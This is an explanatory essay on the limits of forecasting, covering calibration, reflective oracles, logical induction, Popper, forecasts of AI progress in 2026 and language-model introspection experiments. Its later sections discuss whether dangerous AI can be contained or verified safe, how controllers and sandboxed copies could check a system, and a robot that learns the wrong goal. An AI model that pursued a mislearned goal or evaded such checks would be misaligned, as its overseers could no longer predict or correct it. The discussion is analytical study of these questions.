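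If the set of strategies that the players consider possible is expanded to include "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer be in the set. One could add the missing response, but the other player would then have to consider it too and might respond differently. That response would also have to be added, and so on. To avoid this, the set must already contain the best responses to the strategies in it, which makes it a kind of fixed point.

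### Forecasting by lot

A forecaster can instead aim for calibration, which means that the stated chances match how often the events happen. David Oakes and Philip Dawid published proofs in 1985 that no deterministic method can guarantee even calibration. *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) credits Oakes with the first examples of sequences that defeat such a method.

Suppose the forecaster calculates each day's chance of rain from past weather by a fixed rule. An opponent, whom mathematicians call "nature", calculates the same forecast and makes it rain on every day with a forecast below 50 percent and on no other day.

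In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who partly randomises can be calibrated against any opponent who chooses the weather to make the forecasts fail. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and the probability of each forecast, but must choose the weather before seeing which forecast was drawn.

A method from a later proof by Foster shows how this works. The forecaster announces only multiples of 10 percent and keeps a balance for each figure, which is the number of rainy days that followed it minus the number it implied. The balance for 0 percent can't be negative, and the balance for 100 percent can't be positive. If any figure has a balance of zero, the forecaster announces it. Otherwise, two neighbouring figures must have opposite balances, with the lower figure's positive and the higher figure's negative.

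Suppose 40 percent has a balance of +3 and 50 percent has a balance of −2. The forecaster announces 40 percent with probability 2/5 and 50 percent with probability 3/5. Rain would worsen the first balance or improve the second, and a dry day would do the reverse. Multiplying each change by its probability and by the size of the balance it affects gives:

| | Expected harm | Expected repair | Difference |
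|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.4 × 3 × 0.6 = 0.72 | 0.6 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.60 | 0.12 |
| No rain | 0.6 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.60 | 0.4 × 3 × 0.4 = 0.48 | 0.12 |

The small remaining harm to the forecaster is the same for either kind of weather. It comes from the gap between 40 and 50 percent, and the forecaster can reduce it by using a finer scale.

The method fails against a contrarian reader of a public forecast, because that reader sees the figure before acting. Calibration also requires very little knowledge. If wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who always says 50 percent is calibrated but has missed the pattern. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) notes that Foster and Vohra's result can be seen as negative, because an uninformed weather forecaster can use it to imitate an expert who knows the true process.

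### Reflective oracles

In the theory of computation, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers a certain kind of question, even if no program could answer it. An oracle that predicts ordinary programs can't in general predict programs that consult that same oracle, because such a program can ask what it will do itself and then do the opposite. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a kind of oracle that can answer questions about these programs too.

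Their oracle takes a machine M, which may flip coins and consult the oracle, and a threshold p. The question is whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. If M always stops with an output of 0 or 1, the rules are:

- If the probability is above p, the oracle answers yes.
- If it is below p, the oracle answers no.
- If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the oracle returns yes and 1 if it returns no. The machine can make this query about itself through quining, a method by which a program can contain its own text.

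| Chance that the oracle answers yes | Chance that the machine outputs 1 | Answer the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Always no |
| 70% | 30% | Always no |
| 50% | 50% | Any mixture |
| 20% | 80% | Always yes |
| 0% | 100% | Always yes |

Only the row with 50 percent is consistent, so the oracle must answer as if by flipping a fair coin. If the machine asked about a threshold of 30 percent instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 70 percent of the time, and the machine would output 1 with a probability of 30 percent.

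This doesn't contradict Wolpert's theorems, because the oracle gives correct information only about the odds of the machine's outputs, not about what the machine will output on a particular run. The machine can't defeat the oracle by measuring those odds exactly, because the oracle's answers become random at the one threshold where an exact answer would matter.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such an oracle exists for all machines at once, using an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Brouwer's theorem requires a continuous reaction, but the required answer jumps from no to yes as a machine's probability passes the threshold. Allowing every mixture of answers at the threshold fills the jump with a vertical line, so the curve must meet the diagonal. Kakutani's theorem covers such reactions because it allows one input to have a range of results. The proof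 needs infinitely many dimensions because it must find a consistent number for every machine and threshold together.

A reasoner can use the oracle to choose between two actions without simulating anyone. It scales the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

(1 + payoff of action 1 − payoff of action 0) / 2.

The reasoner then asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than one half. If action 1 has an average payoff of 0.8 and action 0 has an average payoff of 0.6, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the reasoner takes action 1. The payoffs may depend on other reasoners that use the oracle in the same way.

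If Holmes and Moriarty both reasoned like this, and the stakes were equal at both stations, each would choose a station at random with equal odds. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such reasoners always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium results from some reflective oracle. The players here are ordinary parts of the world and get their randomness from the oracle, whereas game theory usually treats players as a special kind of thing that can randomise.

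### Bayesian players with a grain of truth

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem for a very large set of hypotheses. The set contains every environment that a coin-flipping machine with access to one reflective oracle can generate. Such a machine can also compute a Bayesian average over these environments and the best strategy for that average. The set therefore includes worlds that contain other Bayesian reasoners who use the same set.

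Wyeth, Hutter, Leike, Taylor and colleagues write in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. They also explain why earlier impossibility results don't apply. One of these, by John Nachbar, applies only if, for every strategy with random choices, the set contains a deterministic strategy that makes only moves the random one might have made. The oracle's set contains random strategies with no such counterpart.

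Another result, by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, concerns games such as matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Rational players choose at random only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value. If the payoffs are changed by tiny random amounts, an exact tie has zero probability, and the players never learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their countable set of games excludes such arbitrary changes, and that the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs to make the values exactly equal. This answer is sound, but it requires the oracle to balance everyone's beliefs very precisely.

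A grain of truth also doesn't guarantee good decisions when players don't know what game they are in. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever while the other always plays heads. The first player, who wins when the coins match, wins two thirds of the rounds but could win them all by always playing heads. Each player assigns a high prior probability to getting zero reward forever after any change of habit, so neither experiments, even if both predict the actual play perfectly.

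The remedy is *Thompson sampling*. The player occasionally draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current weight, and acts for a while as if it were true. This makes the player experiment enough to correct such beliefs. Leike and colleagues prove that if every player does this, the probability that each is playing almost the best response approaches 1, even in an unknown game.

### Beliefs priced like shares

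Bayesian theory usually assumes that a reasoner sees every logical consequence of its hypotheses at once. A real reasoner has to calculate them, and may need to act before it has finished. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes *logical induction*, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements while still working out which are true.

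"Logical Induction" compares beliefs to a stock market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the price is the reasoner's probability for the sentence. If "P" and "not P" each cost 40 cents, a trader can buy one share of each for 80 cents and be sure of getting $1. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits from such mistakes while risking only a limited loss.

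Some sentences cannot be proved or disproved, so their shares never pay out. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the method handles them by considering every assignment of true and false that respects basic logic. Such sentences can then have probabilities above zero, and the probabilities of a sentence and its negation still add up to 1.

*Logical Induction* (2016), the full account by the same group, shows how to calculate suitable prices. For any one trader, there are prices at which it makes no trades. The algorithm combines more and more traders into a single "supertrader" and each day finds prices at which the supertrader has nothing to gain by trading. Each trader's orders must change continuously with the prices, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist.

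Sentences can also be about their own prices. Suppose each day brings a new sentence that means "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price is 40 cents, the sentence is true and anyone who buys a share gains 60 cents. If the price is 60 cents, the sentence is false and anyone who sells a share gains 60 cents. If the price kept landing clearly below or clearly above 50 cents, a trader who bought in the first case and sold in the second would make unlimited profits. The price must therefore approach 50 cents over time.

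Unlike the reflective oracle, which can answer at random, the logical inductor sets a definite price each day, so each day's sentence is definitely true or false. A trader could profit by knowing whether the price was just above or just below 50 cents, but can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents because orders must change continuously with the price. The inductor keeps its beliefs consistent by remaining unsure whether the sentence is true, even though its own calculation of the price settles this.

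### Predicting one's own actions

AIXI predicts only what it will observe, and treats its own actions as choices made from outside the environment. In Meulemans and colleagues' framework, the agent also predicts its own actions. Each of its hypotheses is a *universe*, a program that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent updates its beliefs about the universe when it acts, just as it does when it observes.

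Their convergence theorem states that if the agent's weighted average of universes has a grain of truth, its predictions of everything it will do and observe almost certainly approach the true probabilities. This holds even if the other agents are also learning and the future does not resemble the past. If the agent plans by comparing all possible actions, it must also start by giving every possible history a probability above zero, including histories in which it acts unwisely.

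The second condition prevents a problem that Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If an agent is certain that it will take the $5, then to work out what it would get by taking the $10, it must calculate a probability given an event of probability zero, which is 0/0. Worse, an agent that searches for proofs may prove "if I take the $10, I get nothing" and take the $5 for that reason. Taking the $5 makes the statement true, because in logic any "if" statement with a false first part is true.

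The grain of truth is harder to check for an agent that is part of the true universe than for one outside it, because the agent's behaviour depends on its starting weights. Changing those weights can change what the agent does, and therefore which universe is the true one. To handle this, Meulemans and colleagues construct an oracle that answers questions about the agent's own predictions. It randomises at thresholds, as a reflective oracle does, and they prove that it exists. They also show that ordinary reflective oracles can provide a suitable set of universes.

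Because its own actions count as evidence, the agent chooses as if its choice decided which universe it lives in. Suppose it plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a program very like itself, with these invented weights and payoffs:

| Universe | Weight | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 45% | 3 |
| Both defect | 45% | 1 |
| Only the agent cooperates | 5% | 0 |
| Only the other program cooperates | 5% | 5 |

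If the agent considers cooperating, only the first and third universes remain possible, and its expected payoff is 2.7. If it considers defecting, only the other two remain, and its expected payoff is 1.4, so it cooperates. A reasoner that counted only what its action causes would give the other program a 50 percent chance of cooperating in either case. It would expect 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it would defect.

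Philosophers call these two ways of choosing evidential and causal decision theory, and disagree about which is rational. Meulemans and colleagues defend the evidential kind for an agent that is part of the universe it predicts, since ignoring what its choice reveals about similar agents would make its predictions worse. But the convergence theorem covers only predictions about what actually happens. Suppose an agent believes that any departure from its habits would show that it is in a terrible universe. It then never departs from them, and its predictions about what does happen can all be correct. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any fixed course of behaviour, some beliefs of this kind would make it look best to the agent.

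### The price of each construction

Randomised calibration is the only one of these methods that a forecasting office could use today. It needs only past forecasts and outcomes, but it guarantees agreement only with long-run frequencies, which may provide little information about any particular day.

A computer can run logical induction, though the known algorithm is far too slow for practical use. Its guarantees also hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes. The definition rules out only unlimited profits, so a trader could make a million dollars from the reasoner's mistakes before the prices improved. The price of the sentence about its own price must eventually approach 50 cents, but on any given day it might be 90 cents.

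No program can act as a reflective oracle. If one could, a machine could calculate the oracle's odds of answering yes instead of asking it, and then do the opposite with certainty, leaving no consistent answer. Leike and colleagues found that a program can still approximate one reflective oracle. The program assigns rough answers to the first few questions, checks them for contradictions by running the machines for a few steps, and then adds more questions, greater precision and more steps. When it can't continue consistently, it goes back and changes earlier answers. Each answer eventually settles, but nobody can tell when.

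The reasoners must also share the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues call this a form of "precomputed consistency", because the oracle fixes in advance how everyone's beliefs fit together. Strangers who meet in the real world have no shared oracle. The oracle Meulemans and colleagues propose also requires all the agents to start with the same weights, and it lets them plan only a limited number of steps ahead before relying on a prediction of their own later behaviour. Ordinary reflective oracles avoid both restrictions, but they assign arbitrary outputs to machines that never stop, and these outputs affect the agent's predictions. Any version that runs on a real computer would probably lose the grain of truth, and Meulemans and colleagues leave open how much accuracy would be lost with it.

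## Why a world with AI systems in it is harder to forecast

A forecasting office that has studied banks, firms and households for decades has a fair idea of how they behave. Its records become a poorer guide once banks let AI systems decide whom to lend to and laboratories use them to design drugs. The case that AI makes the world harder to forecast has four steps:

1. AI systems affect events, so a model of the world has to include what they do.
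2. Predicting what a capable system will discover or decide can take as much computation as running it.
3. Other people use the same systems to make forecasts of their own, and act on them.
4. AI systems help to build their successors, so next year's systems will differ from the ones the office has studied.

AI systems do not make every forecast harder. If a bank replaces its loan officers with a system that follows their old rules, a forecaster can keep using the same model of lending. The time hierarchy theorem implies that the output of some programs cannot be predicted much faster than by running them, but nobody has shown that a particular AI system is one of these programs.

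Widespread use of AI also makes secrecy less effective at protecting a forecast. Suppose a trader calculates in January that copper will run short in June. If nobody else can make the calculation, the trader can buy a little at a time, and the price will still jump in June. If a hundred rivals give the same public data to the same AI system, they all buy in January and the price jumps then, just as it would if the forecast had been published.

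People can also become easier to predict when they share an AI system. If most traders follow one system's advice, anyone with access to it can predict their trades by asking it for the same advice. This stops working once the traders ask the system to account for what other traders will do, because each trader's best choice then depends on the others' choices, as it did for Holmes and Moriarty.

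### Popper on the growth of knowledge

Long before AI systems made discoveries, Karl Popper argued that discoveries make history unpredictable. His target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was the belief, which he called historicism, that history follows laws from which we can predict its course. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, quotes Popper's own summary, which runs roughly as follows:

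1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore, we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore, there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicism aims at such a theory, so it fails.

Popper argued that a society can't predict its own future scientific knowledge. His short defence was that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow", which he admitted was not a proof. His longer defence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, was that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results.

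McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that a growing population would soon run out of food. Malthus couldn't have known what people would later learn about farming. Karl Marx's predictions had a further problem, because his own books added to what people knew. Capitalists could read about capitalism's weaknesses and correct them before any revolution.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre made a version of the argument about radically new concepts. Predicting the invention of such a concept requires spelling it out, and anyone who does that has already invented it. *The Hard Problem of Future of Science* gives the example of someone in 1901 who predicts the general theory of relativity. To specify the prediction in enough detail, they would have needed Einstein's field equations.

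Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's claim is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that people will have later but don't have now, then nobody has it now. Similarly, a teacher could truthfully tell a class that they can't know the answers to exam questions whose answers they don't know, but that wouldn't show that the exam contains any such questions.

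The objection is logically correct, but it does little to help a forecaster. Past generations failed to foresee much of what people later learned, and by the article's own account this will probably continue. Popper's argument therefore becomes a generalisation from experience rather than the "strictly logical" result he claimed.

### Forecasting a discovery without making it

People at the beginning of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build it. *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science. Against the Received Wisdom* makes a similar point about fusion power. Nobody knows whether fusion will become commercially useful, but governments pay for expensive experiments because they can expect them to help settle the question. People can therefore forecast that the question will be answered without knowing the answer.

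Sometimes one can even forecast the content of a discovery. The Navier–Stokes problem was whether the equations of fluid flow can break down by producing infinite speeds. Mathematicians knew both possible answers long before anyone had a proof, and could give each a probability. MacIntyre's argument doesn't apply to such questions, because the concepts already exist and only the proof is missing.

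Most of the mathematics that AI systems have produced so far is of this kind. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's view that current systems are starting to automate proof but have shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. If Ord is right, a list of open problems gives a fair idea of what AI might settle next, but not of when it will do so or which methods the proofs will introduce, and a new method may matter more than the theorem.

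Broad forecasts made without the details can also go badly wrong. Before anyone discovered nuclear fission, the chemist Frederick Soddy speculated about atomic bombs, while the Nobel laureate Robert Millikan thought it highly improbable that the atom held much usable energy. Soddy was right, but neither man knew the mechanism that would make such bombs possible, so a government would have had trouble choosing between their forecasts.

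Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, argues that much of what people will know later is unknowable to us now, with facts about the past as the main exception. A forecaster can compensate by being vague. "AI will help to find new medicines within ten years" is very likely to be true, but a drug company can't use it to decide which factory to build.

Popper accepted conditional predictions, such as what a tax cut will do under given conditions. Astronomers can predict eclipses without such conditions because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, but Popper thought modern society was neither. AI could make society even less repetitive. If it doubled the speed of research, the discoveries that would have upset a ten-year forecast would arrive within five years.

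### A test for every program

A forecaster may care more about whether an AI system will do something disastrous than about what it discovers. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proved that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program on that input would harm people.

Suppose a procedure could determine whether any given program will harm people. For any program T, we could write a new program that runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program would harm people exactly when T stops. We could therefore use the procedure to determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

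Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to AI by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no strategy can always both stop such a machine when it would do harm and let it act when it wouldn't.

CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the core of the containment proof goes back to the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, and that it concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers work with particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, particular mathematical statements such as Pythagoras' theorem can be proved, even though no procedure can prove or disprove every statement.

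CSER also questions the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs. Someone with a pencil and enough paper could in principle carry out any program, but people choose the ones that help them, and developers could design an AI system not to run arbitrary programs. CSER adds that a system's effects may still be very hard to predict in practice.

A checker can also avoid the contradiction by sometimes answering "don't know". If it certifies only programs it can prove harmless, and its operators block the rest, they will stop every harmful program, along with some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate solutions exist, with an error rate that might be made arbitrarily small but never zero. A checker that errs only towards caution may be good enough for a safety officer, but an answer of "don't know" doesn't help a forecaster predict what a system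 will do.

### The self-prediction argument

In an essay for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that particular systems can be predictable even if no general method can predict every system. They note that, by the same reasoning, no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will behave like a calculator, yet manufacturers make reliable calculators. They therefore look for an argument that applies to each highly intelligent system individually.

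By a *safety-prediction algorithm* they mean a method for predicting whether running a system will lead only to acceptable outcomes. What counts as acceptable is left open, and might be that humanity survives or that the system never lies to its operators. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If a safety-prediction algorithm existed for a sufficiently intelligent system, the system could use it to predict with certainty the results of any deliberation that bears on whether it acts safely.
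3. Therefore, no such algorithm exists.

They defend the first premise by appealing to intuition. Deliberating means weighing reasons, and until I have weighed them, I may always find that my first guess was wrong. They don't deny that deliberation follows physical laws. Someone else might be able to work out from my brain whether I will choose pasta or ratatouille, but if I tried to do this myself, the calculation would take far longer than choosing.

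The second premise rests on the claims that the algorithm would cover the system's deliberations about safety, that a sufficiently intelligent system can use any mechanism sufficiently simpler than itself, and that the algorithm has to be simpler than the system it applies to.

The first premise has a problem that doesn't depend on any of these claims. One can often be certain of some property of a result without knowing the result. Someone about to add a thousand whole numbers can tell whether the total will be even by counting the odd ones. Similarly, a system that can output only legal chess moves will output a legal one, however long it deliberates. A safety-prediction algorithm only has to establish that the outcome will be acceptable, so the premise has to rule out certainty about acceptability too. The intuition about weighing reasons doesn't support such a strong claim.

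Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that their argument applies only to provable safety, not to predictions that are merely very likely to be right. They note that people make such predictions about their own decisions all the time, such as being fairly confident of not having ice cream for dinner. But they argue that when the stakes are this high, a probability is useful only if someone can prove how large its error might be, and that no reliable method can prove this for the systems likely to become generally intelligent.

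They also cite Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which they take to mean that any controller of a system subject to random disturbances must share the system's structure. A controller for a dangerous AI would then be about as complex as the AI, and possibly as dangerous. But a thermostat regulates the temperature of a room without representing its furniture or air currents. A controller has to track only what affects the quantity it controls, and nobody knows how much it would have to track to keep an AI safe.

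A predictor can be as complex as the system it predicts. For example, developers can run an exact copy of a system in a sealed test environment and watch what it decides. The system itself would gain no shortcut from using the copy, since running it takes as much work as deliberating, so this kind of prediction is compatible with the first premise. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that a predictor might be more complex than its target, but worry that it would then also be intelligent and need its own predictor. They think a complex but unintelligent predictor would avoid this regress, but consider its existence pure speculation.

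Developers might keep the system from using the prediction algorithm by withholding either the algorithm or the system's own code, which the algorithm needs as input. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this an ad hoc answer, because nobody knows how to build a flexible learner that can't learn one fairly simple thing. A system that does use the algorithm won't necessarily falsify the prediction, though. Only a contrarian system would react to the forecast "you will act safely" by acting dangerously. If a system would act safely whether or not it had received the forecast, the forecast is a fixed point, and the system can still deliberate about everything else.

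Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that their assumptions are intuitive and might be wrong. Their argument gives some reason to doubt that anyone will find a short, exact test for the safety of a very capable system, but it doesn't show that such systems are unpredictable in the ordinary sense.

### What can be predicted about an AI system

A beginner playing a strong chess program can be almost certain of losing without being able to predict its next move. If the beginner could predict every move, they could play as well as the program. Greater ability in the program can therefore make the result of a game easier to forecast while making its moves harder to predict.

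A forecaster can expect the stronger of two chess programs to win without predicting its moves, because the rules fix what counts as winning and which moves are possible. This fails when the programs are equally strong, and a forecaster of the economy has to deal with many capable systems working for rival companies. Knowing the result may also not be enough. If an AI system is sure to raise a company's profits, it still matters to everyone else whether it does so by improving the product or by fixing prices.

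Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss the same idea using AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. They accept that one needn't predict its moves, but deny that knowing a system's goals can replace predicting its behaviour. If "goal" is just a name for what the system tends to do, one has to predict its behaviour to know the goal. If the system learned its goal in training, it may have learned a different goal from the intended one. They imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. Given some red paint, it might start painting the floor, because it had learned to seek red ground. Writing a goal directly into the system would solve the problem, but they see no prospect of that for the kinds of AI developers now build.

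Developers can forecast a language model's *training loss*, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. As they use more computing power and data, the loss usually falls along a smooth curve, which they can extend to estimate the loss of a larger model before building it. But models with the same average loss can have different abilities, so developers can't tell from the curve which problems the new model will solve or how people will use it.

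The curve is also what Popper called a trend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he distinguished trends from laws because a trend can change or reverse when the conditions behind it change. A better training method can shift the whole curve, and predicting when someone will find one again requires predicting a discovery.

Developers can also copy a program and run it again, which nobody can do with a central banker. With the same input and the same random choices, the copy should produce the same output. They can vary the input and count how often something goes wrong. If a system gets through 1,000 independent trials without a failure, they can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than 0.3 percent of the time in conditions like those of the test.

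A failure rate of almost 0.3% may be far too high, because a system that people use a million times a day could fail almost 3,000 times a day. Test conditions may also differ from real use, where the system meets people and other AI systems that react to it, which developers can't copy in a test. An outside forecaster usually has no copy of the system to test, and nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet.

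### Forecasts of AI during 2026

Forecasts of AI progress offer a practical test of how well people can foresee discoveries without knowing their content. In 2025, the research group AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop through 2027, with numbers that people could later check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75 percent.

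By April, the same forecasters were surprised in the other direction. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. The term refers to the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, the forecasters wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident.

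Less than three months later, they made a much larger revision. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the developer Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, largely because it was using AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up of that size by November had less than a 4 percent chance. They all now thought that AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive during 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

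The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind in about three months. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2025 one could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize from a foundation. Patel thinks AI research resembles the mathematics AI excels at, because a researcher can try many ideas and measure which work.

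Others who followed the same events still expected these advances in AI to take longer. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (27 November 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

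Careful forecasters, with an explicit model and regular updates, gave less than a 4% chance to something that METR's figures suggest happened within three months. The revisions don't show that the new forecasts are better, since the forecast events haven't happened yet. The revisions also aren't independent of each other, because Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as their biggest single reason for revising, and Patel cites it too.

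Yet the broad outline was foreseeable. Lifland and colleagues estimate that a speed-up of 1.7 came five months earlier than in the 2025 scenario, so the scenario's date was about April 2027. That is a fairly small error for a forecast made more than a year in advance, without knowing which discoveries would cause the speed-up. But the scenario was too fast on other measures, so shifting all its dates by the same amount would have made some of them less accurate.

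### AI systems that help build their successors

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about a feedback loop in which better AI does better AI research, which produces still better AI. Patel reports Anthropic's estimate that its Claude models led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. A forecast of AI progress therefore has to include the work of systems that don't yet exist.

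A loop isn't unpredictable merely because it feeds on itself. Physicists can forecast a nuclear chain reaction if they know how many further reactions each one sets off. The trouble with AI research is that nobody knows the corresponding number very well, and small differences in it have large effects. Suppose the first major improvement takes a year, and each later one takes a fixed percentage more or less time than the one before:

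| Time each improvement takes, compared with the last | Time for ten improvements |
|---|---|
| 20 percent less | 4.5 years |
| 10 percent less | 6.5 years |
| The same | 10 years |
| 10 percent more | 16 years |

Suppose the first improvement to an AI system takes 12 months. If each later improvement takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the first three take about 33 months in total. If each takes 10 percent more, they take about 40. Uncertainty about what counts as an improvement could easily hide that seven-month difference from a forecaster who had seen only those three. By the tenth improvement, the difference is more than nine years.

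The pattern also can't continue forever, because in the top row infinitely many improvements would arrive before the end of the fifth year. Something has to slow the loop first, such as a shortage of computing power or data. Erdil doubts that AI can keep finding much better ways to use a roughly fixed supply of both, and gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it will do so over the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably automate the whole research process soon, and that progress will then accelerate a lot. Measuring the present speed-up can't resolve their disagreement, which is about how long the acceleration would last.

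Even a correct forecast of AI research might be a poor forecast of the economy. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and has seen no dramatic change. Patel has long argued that current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their usefulness in ordinary jobs. A forecasting office would therefore also need to know how quickly later systems will acquire those abilities and how quickly firms will then adopt those systems.

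People who read forecasts can also affect what happens. Lifland and colleagues expect systems that can replace human researchers to arrive in 2027 only if nobody deliberately slows development, and they urge companies and governments to slow it. If their readers do so, the condition will not be met and nobody will learn whether the forecast was right. If a company instead reads the forecast as a warning that its rivals are about to win, it may hurry, and the systems could arrive sooner than if the forecast had not been published.

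## What experiments on language models show about self-prediction and about being predicted

Researchers can test how well a language model predicts its own behavior by asking what it would do in some situation, running it in that situation many times and comparing the results with its answer. This matters to a forecasting office that relies on such a model, because the model's advice may affect next year's economy. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that an intelligent system could predict its own deliberation with certainty, and no experiment can settle whether they are right.

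A model can predict its own answer correctly without having any information about itself. For example, it may predict that it will name Paris as the capital of France only because almost every model gives that answer. To test for self-knowledge, researchers give a second model the same information and ask it to predict the first model's answers. If the first model predicts its own answers better than the second does, it has *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that an outsider lacks.

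### Predicting a single answer

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a language model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They fine-tuned models, or trained them further on a narrow set of examples, to predict properties of their own answers, such as whether an answer would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They also trained a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from a record of its answers. The first model predicted itself better, but only on simple tasks.

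Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that Binder's team acknowledged a model might predict its own behavior by simulating itself. Asked for the second word of its answer to a question, the model could work out the whole answer internally and print only that word. This is a kind of privileged access, because an outsider would have to run the model to do the same, but the model would not be consulting any description of itself.

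Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, looked for privileged access in models not trained for it. They studied *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan had earlier asked models to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. They counted a correct judgement as introspection if the temperature had helped to cause it.

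Song and colleagues thought this too generous. They propose that a system introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. A patient who reads a thermometer and concludes that they have a fever hasn't introspected, because anyone else could have read the thermometer.

They asked four models from OpenAI and Google for factual, neutral or crazy sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always judged their temperature to be high after writing a crazy sentence and low after writing a factual one, whatever the real setting was. When the researchers kept only the clearly high and clearly low temperatures, the models' judgments were no better than chance, and the models were no better at judging their own temperature than one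 another's.

Temperature is hard for a model to report, though, because the setting acts on the network's output and not inside the network. The model has little evidence of it except its own text. The experiment shows that a plausible self-report can come from general knowledge about how models write, but a model might still have access to other facts about itself.

### Detecting a planted concept

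Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can access something inside its own network. As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Lindsey recorded the activations for a text in capital letters and subtracted those for a comparison text, which left a pattern representing "all caps". He then added this pattern to the activations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 during a conversation about whether anyone had injected a thought. The model reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting.

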